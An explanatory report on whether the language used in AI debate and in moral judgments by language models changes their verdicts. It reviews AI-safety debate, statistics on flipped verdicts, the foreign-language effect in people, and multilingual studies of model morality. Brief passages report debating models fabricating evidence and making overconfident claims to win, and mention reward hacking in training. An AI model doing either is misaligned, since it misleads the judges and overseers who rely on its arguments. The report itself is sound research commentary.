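# Does the language of deliberation change what AI debate concludes?

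## How an AI debate works and where language enters it

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or AI judge decides between them. Researchers study it mainly as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, so that a judge who could not settle the question alone may still be able to tell which argument holds up under attack.

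The debaters today are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. They debate entirely in text, which has to be in some language. If the same question led to one verdict when argued in Hindi and another when argued in English, at least one verdict would seem to depend partly on the language rather than the merits. Testing for this takes some care, because a verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to language.

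### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure while working at OpenAI. They started from a limit of training by human approval. A person can approve or reject a robot's backflip without being able to do one, and trainers can turn such approvals into a reward. This stops working once the person can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but the flaws might themselves be too subtle to judge, or the criticism might be mistaken. Irving and colleagues proposed to let this regress play out as a game:

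1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Debate depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but a mathematical example shows why it might. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a very large number, and Bob thinks her figure is false. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and one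 easy test to catch a false total. The example assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. They also worry that human judges may believe what they want to hear.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate without language. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit was in an image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels.

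Debates in words have given weaker results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then to read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and many judges started out wrong because the experimenters had balanced the groups so that about half held a false belief about the topic. When weaker AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. All the human judges had English as their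 first language.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of accepting them on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But models might well have these abilities in one language and lack them in another, which is one reason to suspect that language could matter.

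### Two relatives of debate

Much of the research literature uses "debate" for something else. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over multiple rounds. The copies had no assigned sides, and no outside judge chose a winner. "Multi-agent discussion" is a better name for this. On arithmetic problems, three copies that conferred reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without conferring.

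The benefit is not reliable. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) used the same procedure with a majority vote at the end, and every group tested did worse on a set of common-sense questions after talking than before. The procedure can also overlap with debate. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a supervising model breaks ties.

Debate and discussion reward different behavior and fail in different ways. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not it is right. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found made-up evidence and overconfident claims in the transcripts of competitive debates. In discussions, agents that aim to agree tend to drop disagreements that would have exposed an error. Language could therefore distort a debate by swaying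 the judge, and a discussion by making one participant's answer more or less persuasive to the others.

Tools that draft consensus statements are even further from AI debate. In the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), people supply the opinions and the AI looks for a text that the group can accept.

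### Following one question through

Irving and colleagues illustrate their debate game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The debaters could argue in English even if the traveler speaks Spanish.

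Language can first affect a debate through the question. The language the question is written in, called the input language, can carry information that nobody meant to include. Alice objects to Bali on the assumption that the traveler is American and can fly to Alaska without a passport, but a traveler from Madrid needs one for either trip. A model that treats Spanish as a hint about where the traveler lives might recommend something else, and that change would not be a mistake.

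The debaters then present their arguments, and the language they argue in is the language of deliberation. Many current models also write out private reasoning before they argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate in training, with a weaker AI judge supplying the rewards, and let each debater reason in private, where neither the judge nor the opponent could see. A model could reason in English and then argue in Spanish, so the language of reasoning has to be considered separately. Written reasoning is also distinct from the model's internal computation. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* that they study only the visible text, which may not reflect what goes on inside the model.

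The judge then reads a transcript, which may be the original or a translation. A word limit allows more argument in some languages than in others, since one Finnish word often expresses what takes three or four words in English. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words a turn.

The judge's instructions are also written in a particular language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Someone translating this into Spanish must choose a word for "useful," and if the experimenter leaves the instructions in English, the judge reads them in one language and the debate in another.

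Finally, language enters through any translation between these stages. If Bob's "only two weeks" is translated for the judge as "at least two weeks," and the traveler leaves in sixteen days, the mistranslation may have decided the debate. An experiment that switches everything from English to Spanish at once can show that the verdict changed, but to learn why, the experimenter has to change one part while keeping the others fixed.

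### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose that a model judges 1,000 moral dilemmas twice, under two conditions, and must each time find the person in the story guilty or innocent. In 60 dilemmas the verdict goes from guilty to innocent, and in 40 it goes the other way. If the model found half of the people guilty the first time, the results look like this:

| | Innocent the second time | Guilty the second time | Total |
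|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty the first time | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Innocent the first time | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

A verdict flip occurs when the same item gets a different verdict under the two conditions. There are 100 flips here, so the flip rate is 10%. The net shift is the change in the overall share of one verdict. The share of innocent verdicts rises from 50% to 52%, a net shift of only 2 points, because 40 of the flips in one direction cancel 40 in the other. The net shift shows whether the second condition makes the model more lenient overall. The flips matter more for the people in the stories, because 100 of them would get a different verdict.

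The net shift equals the flip rate multiplied by how lopsided the flips are. Here that is 10% times 20%, or 2 points, because 60 of every 100 flips go one way and 40 go the other. A model that flipped only 40 verdicts, 30 one way and 10 the other, would have the same net shift. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proved a similar identity for multiple-choice tests in which the order of the options changes, and recommends reporting both factors. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise defines the change in overall accuracy separately from the probability that an answer changes at all.

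A small change in overall accuracy can hide many changed verdicts when gains and losses cancel out. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, then had it judge a single adviser's arguments. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, from 51.5% to 48%, but it fell from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those with the false one. The two groups were the same size, so at least 13.5% of all verdicts must have changed.

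McNemar's test, a common significance test for such before-and-after data, has the same limitation. It ignores the verdicts that didn't change and tests whether those that did are split more unevenly between the two directions than fair coin tosses would be. In 100 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 occurs about 6% of the time, so many researchers would report no significant difference, even though one verdict in ten had changed.

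Agreement needs a correction of its own. Two judges who each convict half of the time, at random, will agree on about half of the cases. Kappa removes this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. If both judges convict 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% observed agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. A high percentage of matching verdicts therefore means little unless we know how often each verdict occurs.

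### Why a flip needs a baseline

If the first condition in the 100-flip example was English and the second Spanish, the change of language may not have caused all 100 flips. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same English question differently when asked again. It may also answer differently after a harmless change of phrasing. The Spanish text is also only one of many possible translations.

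The wording baseline is how often verdicts change when someone rewords the question, or asks it again unchanged, in the same language. A 10% flip rate between English and Spanish is weak evidence of a language effect if an English paraphrase flips 8% of verdicts, but much stronger evidence if the paraphrase flips only 1%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that small surface edits flipped 7.5% of moral verdicts, largely within the 4–13% rate at which verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again.

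Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough estimate, because verdicts on the same borderline dilemmas tend to flip under any disturbance. The net shift is somewhat easier to interpret, because random variation between repeats pushes verdicts both ways and should roughly cancel over many items. A large net shift is therefore hard to attribute to chance alone. But a paraphrase or translation can still push verdicts in one direction, for instance by using a harsher verb for what the person did.

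Good designs separate these sources step by step. Sun and colleagues paraphrased each question in English and ran the paraphrases through the same pipeline as the translations. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, went further with a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. They put every item to each model four times in each language to measure randomness, and paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages to measure the effect of wording. They also added independent Spanish and French translations. If two Spanish versions differ from each other as much as either differs from the English, translation alone is enough to explain the difference between Spanish and English.

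The baseline also has to use the same model and items as the comparison between languages. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that some models almost never changed their verdicts when a question was repeated, while others often did, and that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. A 10% flip rate could therefore be unusual for one model on clear-cut dilemmas but ordinary for another on hard ones.

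## The same moral dilemma put in several languages

Research on people first raised the suspicion that a moral verdict might depend on the language of the question. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which readers imagine standing on a footbridge while a small train heads for five people on the track below. The five will die unless the reader pushes a heavy man into the train's path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, because it saves the most lives. Refusing is the deontological choice, because it follows a rule, here the rule against killing.

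In their first experiment, 317 people in four countries read the dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one, with chance deciding which. Of those reading in their native language, 20% would push the man, against 33% of those reading in a foreign language. The second experiment had 725 students and a cleverer design. Some were native Spanish speakers who had learned English, and the others were native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The share willing to push was:

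| | Read in Spanish | Read in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

How often people chose to push depended on whether the language was foreign to them. If Spanish brought more collectivist norms to mind, both groups should have pushed more often in Spanish, but the native Spanish speakers pushed less. A translation error doesn't explain the difference either, because 18% of one group and 47% of the other chose to push after reading the same English text.

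The students were not guessing either. Overall, the share willing to push rose from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one. Guessing could produce that rise only if about 81% of the foreign-language readers answered at random. The students also read the switch dilemma, in which pulling a switch diverts the train onto a track where it kills one man. That much guessing would have lowered support for pulling the switch from 81% to about 56%, but 80% of the foreign-language readers still supported it.

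Each student answered in only one language, so the experiment measures the net shift in verdicts but not how many students would have changed their verdict in another language. Everyone in a classroom also read in the same language, but the significance test treated the students as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

### Less feeling or fewer rules

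Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls emotion, so the thought of shoving a man to his death is less horrifying and people give more weight to the five lives it would save. Pulling a switch is less upsetting to begin with, which would explain why language made no difference in that dilemma. The effect was also larger among students who rated their foreign language below average (32 points) than among more proficient students (20 points).

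Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. They found the same effect among Italian students (12.8% in the native language, 40% in a foreign one) and Chinese students (9.7% and 22.2%). They also asked the Chinese students how upset, worried and sad each dilemma made them. Distress was lower in English by about the same amount for both dilemmas, but only the footbridge verdicts changed. They found no statistical evidence that the lower distress accounted for the change in verdicts. They suggest instead that social and moral rules come to mind less readily in a foreign language.

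Research on lying fits this second account fairly well. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, people reading in a foreign language find black lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable. Reduced sensitivity to norms would explain both shifts, because norms condemn black lies and encourage white ones. Another possibility is that people reason worse in a foreign language. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which interfering with people's thinking lowered the quality of their moral judgments. However, when some of Costa and colleagues' students also tried three logic problems, 60% of those working in a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those working in their native language.

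Later research suggests the effect is much smaller. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 9,672 people and found a standardized difference of 0.23, conventionally considered small. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, where someone must harm the victim directly, and not reliably different from zero for impersonal ones such as the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology*, another review, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas fell below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

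Researchers still disagree about whether proficiency changes the foreign language effect. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, covered 38 moral experiments and found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were, but not on how well people knew the foreign one. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, sorted 57 experiments by proficiency and concluded otherwise. Nearly 85% of the experiments that tested personal dilemmas on people with an intermediate command of the language found the effect, but the results for highly proficient speakers were inconsistent. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the different scales researchers have used to measure proficiency.

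Much of the evidence also comes from one scenario, the footbridge dilemma. In an experiment that Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues reviewed, the effect was absent across 22 personal dilemmas taken together and appeared only in that one. In *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 255 Chinese speakers of English 14 dilemmas chosen for being upsetting and hard to decide. Those qualities should have favored the effect, but utilitarian choices made up 55.3% of answers in Chinese and 57.1% in English, a difference well within chance. The striking figures from 2014 probably reflect the footbridge dilemma, and students with a moderate command of a language, more than moral judgment in general.

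### First tests on models

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the Defining Issues Test in six languages. The test presents a dilemma and asks which considerations matter most in deciding it. A higher score means more weight on general principles and less on self-interest or existing rules. All three models scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, with no clear ranking among the last four. The models' verdicts on the dilemmas also varied considerably by language.

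*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) was a much larger study, testing 19 models in over 100 languages. It compared the models' answers with human ones from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, which collected over 40 million judgments from more than 200 countries and territories. The researchers translated dilemmas of this kind and measured the models' preferences on six dimensions: species, gender, fitness, status, age and the number of lives. They also reworded the prompts to see whether the answers stayed the same. The main result was that the models' agreement with people varied significantly by language.

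An uneven match shows that models fit some communities better than others, which is worth knowing, but it does not by itself show that the language changed the answers. The match depends on both the model's preferences in a language and the preferences of the people who speak it. Because these populations disagree with each other, a model that gave identical answers in every language would still match some of them better than others.

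### "One Model, Many Morals"

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, approached this problem by varying whose judgments counted as correct. They ran 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The answer keys came from three places:

- **English speakers.** MoralExceptQA has 148 cases of possibly justified rule-breaking, and the much larger ETHICS collection covers duty, justice, virtue, well-being and common sense. The researchers machine-translated both into the other five languages.
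- **Chinese speakers.** From CMoralEval they took 6,072 items and machine-translated them out of Chinese.
- **Speakers of each language.** UniMoral supplied 194 items per language, with native speakers of that language choosing the right action.

The models did not always do best in the language the answer key came from. Farid and colleagues scored them with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for getting both kinds of verdict right. English came first on every English-origin test, with scores from 0.72 to 0.93. On the Chinese-origin items, Russian came first with 0.51, and English also scored higher than Chinese. On the native items, the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

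Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the answer key can explain the English advantage on its own. That seems right, but some of the scores are too low to show much about morals. Each Chinese-origin item paired a situation with either the correct action or an incorrect one, and the model had to say whether the action was permissible. If the two kinds were about equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5. The top score was 0.51, so the models did hardly better than guessing at matching the Chinese answer key in any language, and the order of the languages means little.

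The Hindi score on the native items is 0.32, slightly below the 0.33 a model would get by giving the same answer every time on a two-way test with evenly split answers. This looks more like failure at the task than a different morality. In one example from the paper, a model had to decide whether a person has a good excuse for no longer exercising with a trainer when the trainer is taking a break because of overwork. The model accepted the excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and produced no readable verdict in Hindi.

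Results by model size were mixed. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models improved most in Arabic and Hindi, as one would expect if the gap came from weak language skills. But the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in both languages than some smaller models in its family.

English, Spanish and Russian allow a fairer comparison. On the native items, the models' verdicts differed between any two of these languages in only 9–13% of cases, yet the score fell by 18 points from English to Russian. So few changed verdicts can hardly explain the whole drop. Much of it probably arose because Russian speakers judged the cases differently from English speakers, while the models gave mostly the same answers. This assumes that the scenarios match across languages, as a case-by-case comparison requires, but Farid and colleagues also describe them as independently collected in each language. If they don't match,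 the English cases may just have been easier.

Flip rates were higher on the translated items. For English-origin items, verdicts differed between English and Spanish in 18% of cases and between English and Chinese in 21%. It is hard to say how much of this is due to language, because Farid and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset and language and do not report how often verdicts change when a prompt is reworded in the same language. An unlucky phrase in the Arabic prompt would affect every Arabic answer. To check the translations, the researchers plotted small samples of scenarios by meaning and found that the versions of each story sat close together. This check would catch a garbled story but might miss a verb that was harsher in one language. The models also had to reason in the language of the prompt, so the design cannot separate the effect of the input language from that of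 the reasoning language. A two-by-two experiment at Ghent University did separate them.

The written reasoning varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 label the ethical theories behind the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their best model. Utilitarianism was the most common theory in five of the six languages, and deontology was the most common in Hindi. An expert checked 40 explanations and mostly agreed with the labels, but all the explanations came from a single model.

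### Bribes and taxes in nine languages

Perhaps language matters more for acts whose wrongness depends on where one lives, such as dodging taxes, which pay for hospitals in some places and are stolen by officials in others. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, reasoned that people who live with corrupt officials and weak courts write about such acts differently, and that models might learn this difference from their texts. If so, a model should be more lenient about a bribe in Bengali than in Danish.

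Powdthavee tested six leading models in nine languages. The first study collected 48,128 ratings and used prompts that named the institutions openly, such as one about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Ratings differed between languages no more for these cases than for private matters such as deceiving a friend. The study also compared DeepSeek, a Chinese-made model, with Western models on the Mandarin prompts about institutions. Powdthavee reports null results for this comparison and for the study's other four hypotheses.

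One possible reason is that safety training has taught models to recognize words associated with corruption and give the same stock response in every language. The second study therefore added ambiguous versions, which kept the situation but left out those words. Powdthavee measured how much each story's average rating varied across the nine languages. Compared with the private stories, the variation was significantly larger for the ambiguous stories (p = 0.007) but not for the explicit ones (p = 0.14).

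The evidence that ambiguity increases the effect of language is inconclusive. Powdthavee's main preregistered test compared ambiguous stories with explicit ones directly, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). When one comparison is significant and another is not, the difference between them may still be due to chance. The effects were also small. Even for the most divisive ambiguous story, the standard deviation across languages was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found verdicts least stable in morally ambiguous cases, so a change of wording alone might spread the ambiguous ratings more than the clear ones.

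The link to institutions is even weaker. Powdthavee compared all 36 pairs of languages, using indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom to measure how far apart their countries' institutions were. In the ambiguous condition, the correlation between this distance and the difference in moral ratings was 0.16, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Powdthavee found an association only after seeing the data and leaving out Chinese, and labeled that analysis exploratory.

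### Whether a language brings its speakers' morals

Some evidence suggests that a model prompted in Hindi answers somewhat as a Hindi speaker would. Aksoy (2025), cited by Farid and colleagues, tested models in eight languages and found that the weight they gave to moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority changed with the language. In some of Powdthavee's ambiguous stories, models were stricter in Danish and Japanese and more lenient in Hindi and Bengali, roughly in line with how well institutions work where people speak those languages. The emphasis on duty in Farid and colleagues' Hindi explanations also fits earlier research on South Asian values.

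A model's verdicts could plausibly differ by language because it learns each language from texts that its speakers wrote. Farid and colleagues looked for traces of this influence in OLMo-2, a model with searchable training data. When it answered in Chinese, about 89% of the web pages that shared phrases with its answers were in Chinese. But a shared phrase does not prove that the page shaped the verdict. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers exactly matched training text, and the rates in the other languages were similarly low.

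If models adopted the values of each language's speakers, their answers would move toward those speakers' answers, not just change with the language. The evidence for this is mostly negative. Farid and colleagues tested whether the values of the people who judged the UniMoral cases, as reported in a questionnaire, predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none did. Care, often described as a nearly universal moral concern, predicted nothing in any of the six languages. Fairness was linked to the models' choices in opposite directions in English and Spanish. Farid and colleagues also gave the models a moral questionnaire and, like Aksoy, got different profiles in different languages, but they put little weight on this because such answers can change with the phrasing of the prompt.

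Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues in which all the leading models, including Chinese ones, gave moral answers closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people, even when prompted in Mandarin. Switching the language or asking the model to play a Chinese person brought its answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people. In Powdthavee's own data, the ratings in Danish and Chinese were nearly identical, although no two languages in the sample were further apart on the institutional indices.

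So the language of the prompt can change a model's verdicts without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it. Running an AI debate in Hindi probably won't show what Hindi speakers think, whether or not verdicts ought to differ between communities.

### Why models are not like bilingual people

The model results only weakly resemble the foreign-language effect in people. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, using Spanish or English made people more utilitarian only if they had learned it as a foreign language. For most models, the closest equivalent to a native language is English, which dominates their training data, so by analogy their reasoning should be more utilitarian in other languages. But in Hindi, where Farid and colleagues' models did worst, the explanations leaned toward duty.

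The human effect is also selective. Foreign-language readers judged the switch dilemma much as native readers did, and Geipel and colleagues found no difference on a simple choice between a bus and a train. The experimenters had excluded people who did not understand the text well enough. Farid and colleagues' models did worse in Hindi and Arabic across many kinds of moral question, which makes them more like the people Costa and colleagues excluded than the ones they kept.

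The proposed explanations don't carry over easily to models either. These model studies don't measure anything like distress. The explanation based on access to norms fits better, since a model might have seen fewer Hindi than English statements of what is forbidden. But that predicts less appeal to rules in Hindi, whereas Farid and colleagues found more.

The crossed design is the part of the human research most worth borrowing. A model trained mainly on Chinese text and another trained mainly on English would each answer the same dilemmas in both languages. If a foreign language affects models as it affects people, switching from Chinese to English should shift the two models' answers in opposite directions.

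## Language of the question versus language of the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports a model's judgments of a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for only six months. The model condemned the parents when it read the story and reasoned about it in English, but supported them when it did both in Chinese.

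That comparison changes both the language of the story and the language of the reasoning. The Chinese text may have portrayed the parents more favorably, or the model may have applied a different standard when it reasoned in Chinese. Li and colleagues therefore also had models read a story in one language and reason in the other. In the paternity case, the model condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English and supported them whenever it reasoned in Chinese, whichever version of the story it had read.

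A year earlier, *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) had found that translating moral dilemmas changed the verdicts of five models. The newer experiment also helps show where such changes come from.

### Four combinations of language

The first set of stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Li and colleagues collected 847 posts, and the forum's users had ruled against the narrator in 53.6% of them. The second set had 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, the Chinese collection that Farid and colleagues also used. The Ghent team rewrote these dilemmas in the first person to match the Reddit posts. According to the Chinese answer key, half of the narrators were in the wrong. Language models translated each set into the other language.

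Each story then went to the models in four conditions, with the story and the written reasoning each in English or Chinese. A standing instruction set the reasoning language, for example "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." Nine models from 2025 completed all four conditions: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, GPT-OSS, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and Qwen3. Four other models took part only in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions.

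Li and colleagues measured how often a model found the narrator in the wrong. Suppose that one model gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 40% | 32% |
| Chinese story | 43% | 33% |

The effect of reasoning language is the average absolute change along the two rows, or (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9 points. The same calculation for the columns gives the effect of input language, or (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 points.

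Ignoring the sign stops opposite changes from canceling out, but it also keeps pure noise from averaging to zero. If 18% of the verdicts on 847 stories flipped, each equally likely to go either way, the measured effect would still be about 1.2 points.

### The drift toward leniency

Switching the reasoning language changed a model's share of guilty verdicts about twice as much as switching the input language did. On the Reddit posts, the average change was 7.16 points for the reasoning language and 3.46 for the input language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34.

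Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. In a regression on individual verdicts, this effect was significant in both sets of stories (p < 0.001), but the story's language had no significant overall effect. When both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese instead of English, guilty verdicts on the Reddit posts fell by about 6 points on average across the 13 models.

Nearly all the models were already more lenient than people, so the drift toward leniency took them further from human judgments. On the Chinese dilemmas, their average share of guilty verdicts fell from about 33% in the all-English condition to 29% in the all-Chinese one, moving away from the Chinese annotators' 50%.

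Li and colleagues compare the drift to the foreign-language effect in people. Some of their models come from Chinese companies and others from Western ones, which allows a rough test of this comparison. If the models showed a foreign-language effect, the Chinese-made ones should be stricter in Chinese. Instead, four of the five became more lenient in Chinese on the Reddit posts, and all five did on the Chinese dilemmas. But these models also learned from a lot of English text, so the result is only modest evidence against the comparison.

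The effects differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted Ernie's results by more than 20 points, while changing either language shifted Claude's by less than 3.

The exact effect sizes are also uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Recalculating the Reddit effects from the published verdict shares gives about 11 points for reasoning language and 7 for input language, rather than the reported 7 and 3. Grok's verdict shares shift by 19 points when the reasoning language changes, but in another table only 12% of its verdicts flip. These two figures can't both be right for the same stories, because the net shift can't exceed the flip rate. On the Chinese dilemmas, the recalculated effects are about 6 and 2 points. Reasoning language has the larger effect in every version, but the factor of two is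 only approximate.

### Flips in both directions

Counting verdict flips gives a different picture. These are averages over the nine models:

| | Average shift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, reasoning language changed | 7.16 points | 17.8% |
| Reddit posts, input language changed | 3.46 points | 18.3% |
| Chinese dilemmas, reasoning language changed | 6.88 points | 13.1% |
| Chinese dilemmas, input language changed | 3.34 points | 16.1% |

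For most models, changing the language of a Reddit post flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. The main exceptions were Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok and GLM on the Chinese dilemmas, where changing the dilemma's language flipped clearly more verdicts (17.1% against 10.1% for Claude).

The likely explanation is that changing the reasoning language flips verdicts mostly in one direction, while changing the input language flips them more evenly in both. This is an inference from the tables. The net shift equals the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the shares of flips in each direction, so the Reddit averages imply a split of about 70 to 30 for reasoning language and 60 to 40 for input language. Li and colleagues also compared 13,017 pairs of judgments that differed only in reasoning language. The verdict flipped in 19.34% of pairs, and 67.9%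 of those flips went from guilty to innocent, a net shift of about 6.9 points. With Chinese stories, some models became stricter and others more lenient, which is why the regression found no overall effect.

Changing both languages at once flipped 22.3% of the Reddit verdicts, far less than 36%, the sum of the rates for changing each language alone. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that either change flips the verdicts on many of the same stories, although they estimated this overlap from the rates instead of counting the stories.

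Verdicts on fragile stories may also change for reasons unrelated to language. Li and colleagues ran each condition once and did not measure how much rewording alone changes the verdicts. The nearest substitute comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who used posts from the same forum but different models and five possible verdicts instead of two. Small edits changed few verdicts, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Only a little over half of the verdict changes caused by altering the story were switches between blaming the narrator and not blaming them, so the rates would be lower with only two verdicts. Language seems to matter more than small edits, and roughly as much as how the story is told or how the verdict is requested.

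A change of format can also push verdicts in one direction. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, with no instruction to judge, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. So the lopsided flips in the Ghent experiment are not by themselves evidence that language caused them.

### Milder judgments or different values

A model could become more lenient because it applies the same values less harshly, or because it starts to care about different things. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. They worked with care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and divided authority into family and institutional authority. Five language models rated each story from −2 to 2 on how much each concern mattered to the narrator. A regression then related these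 ratings to the verdicts:

log-odds of a guilty verdict = baseline severity + the sum of (weight × rating) over all the concerns

If only the baseline changes, the model has become uniformly harsher or milder, whereas a change in the order of the weights means its priorities have changed.

The order of the weights stayed much the same across language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The baseline did change, and on the Reddit posts the reasoning language shifted it about twice as much as the input language did. The clearest case is Ernie, whose baseline on English posts was +0.218 when it reasoned in English and −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese. For a story that scores zero on every concern, this lowers the chance of a guilty verdict from about 55% to 33%. Ernie's weight on care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.753.

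Li and colleagues conclude that the models' priorities stay the same but the severity of their judgments changes. This fits Farid and colleagues' finding that written reasoning varied less by language than verdicts did.

However, the evidence for stable priorities is weaker than the evidence for changing severity. With seven weights, a correlation of 0.88 allows three pairs of adjacent weights to swap ranks. The ratings are also other models' estimates of the narrator's concerns, not the reasons the judging model gave.

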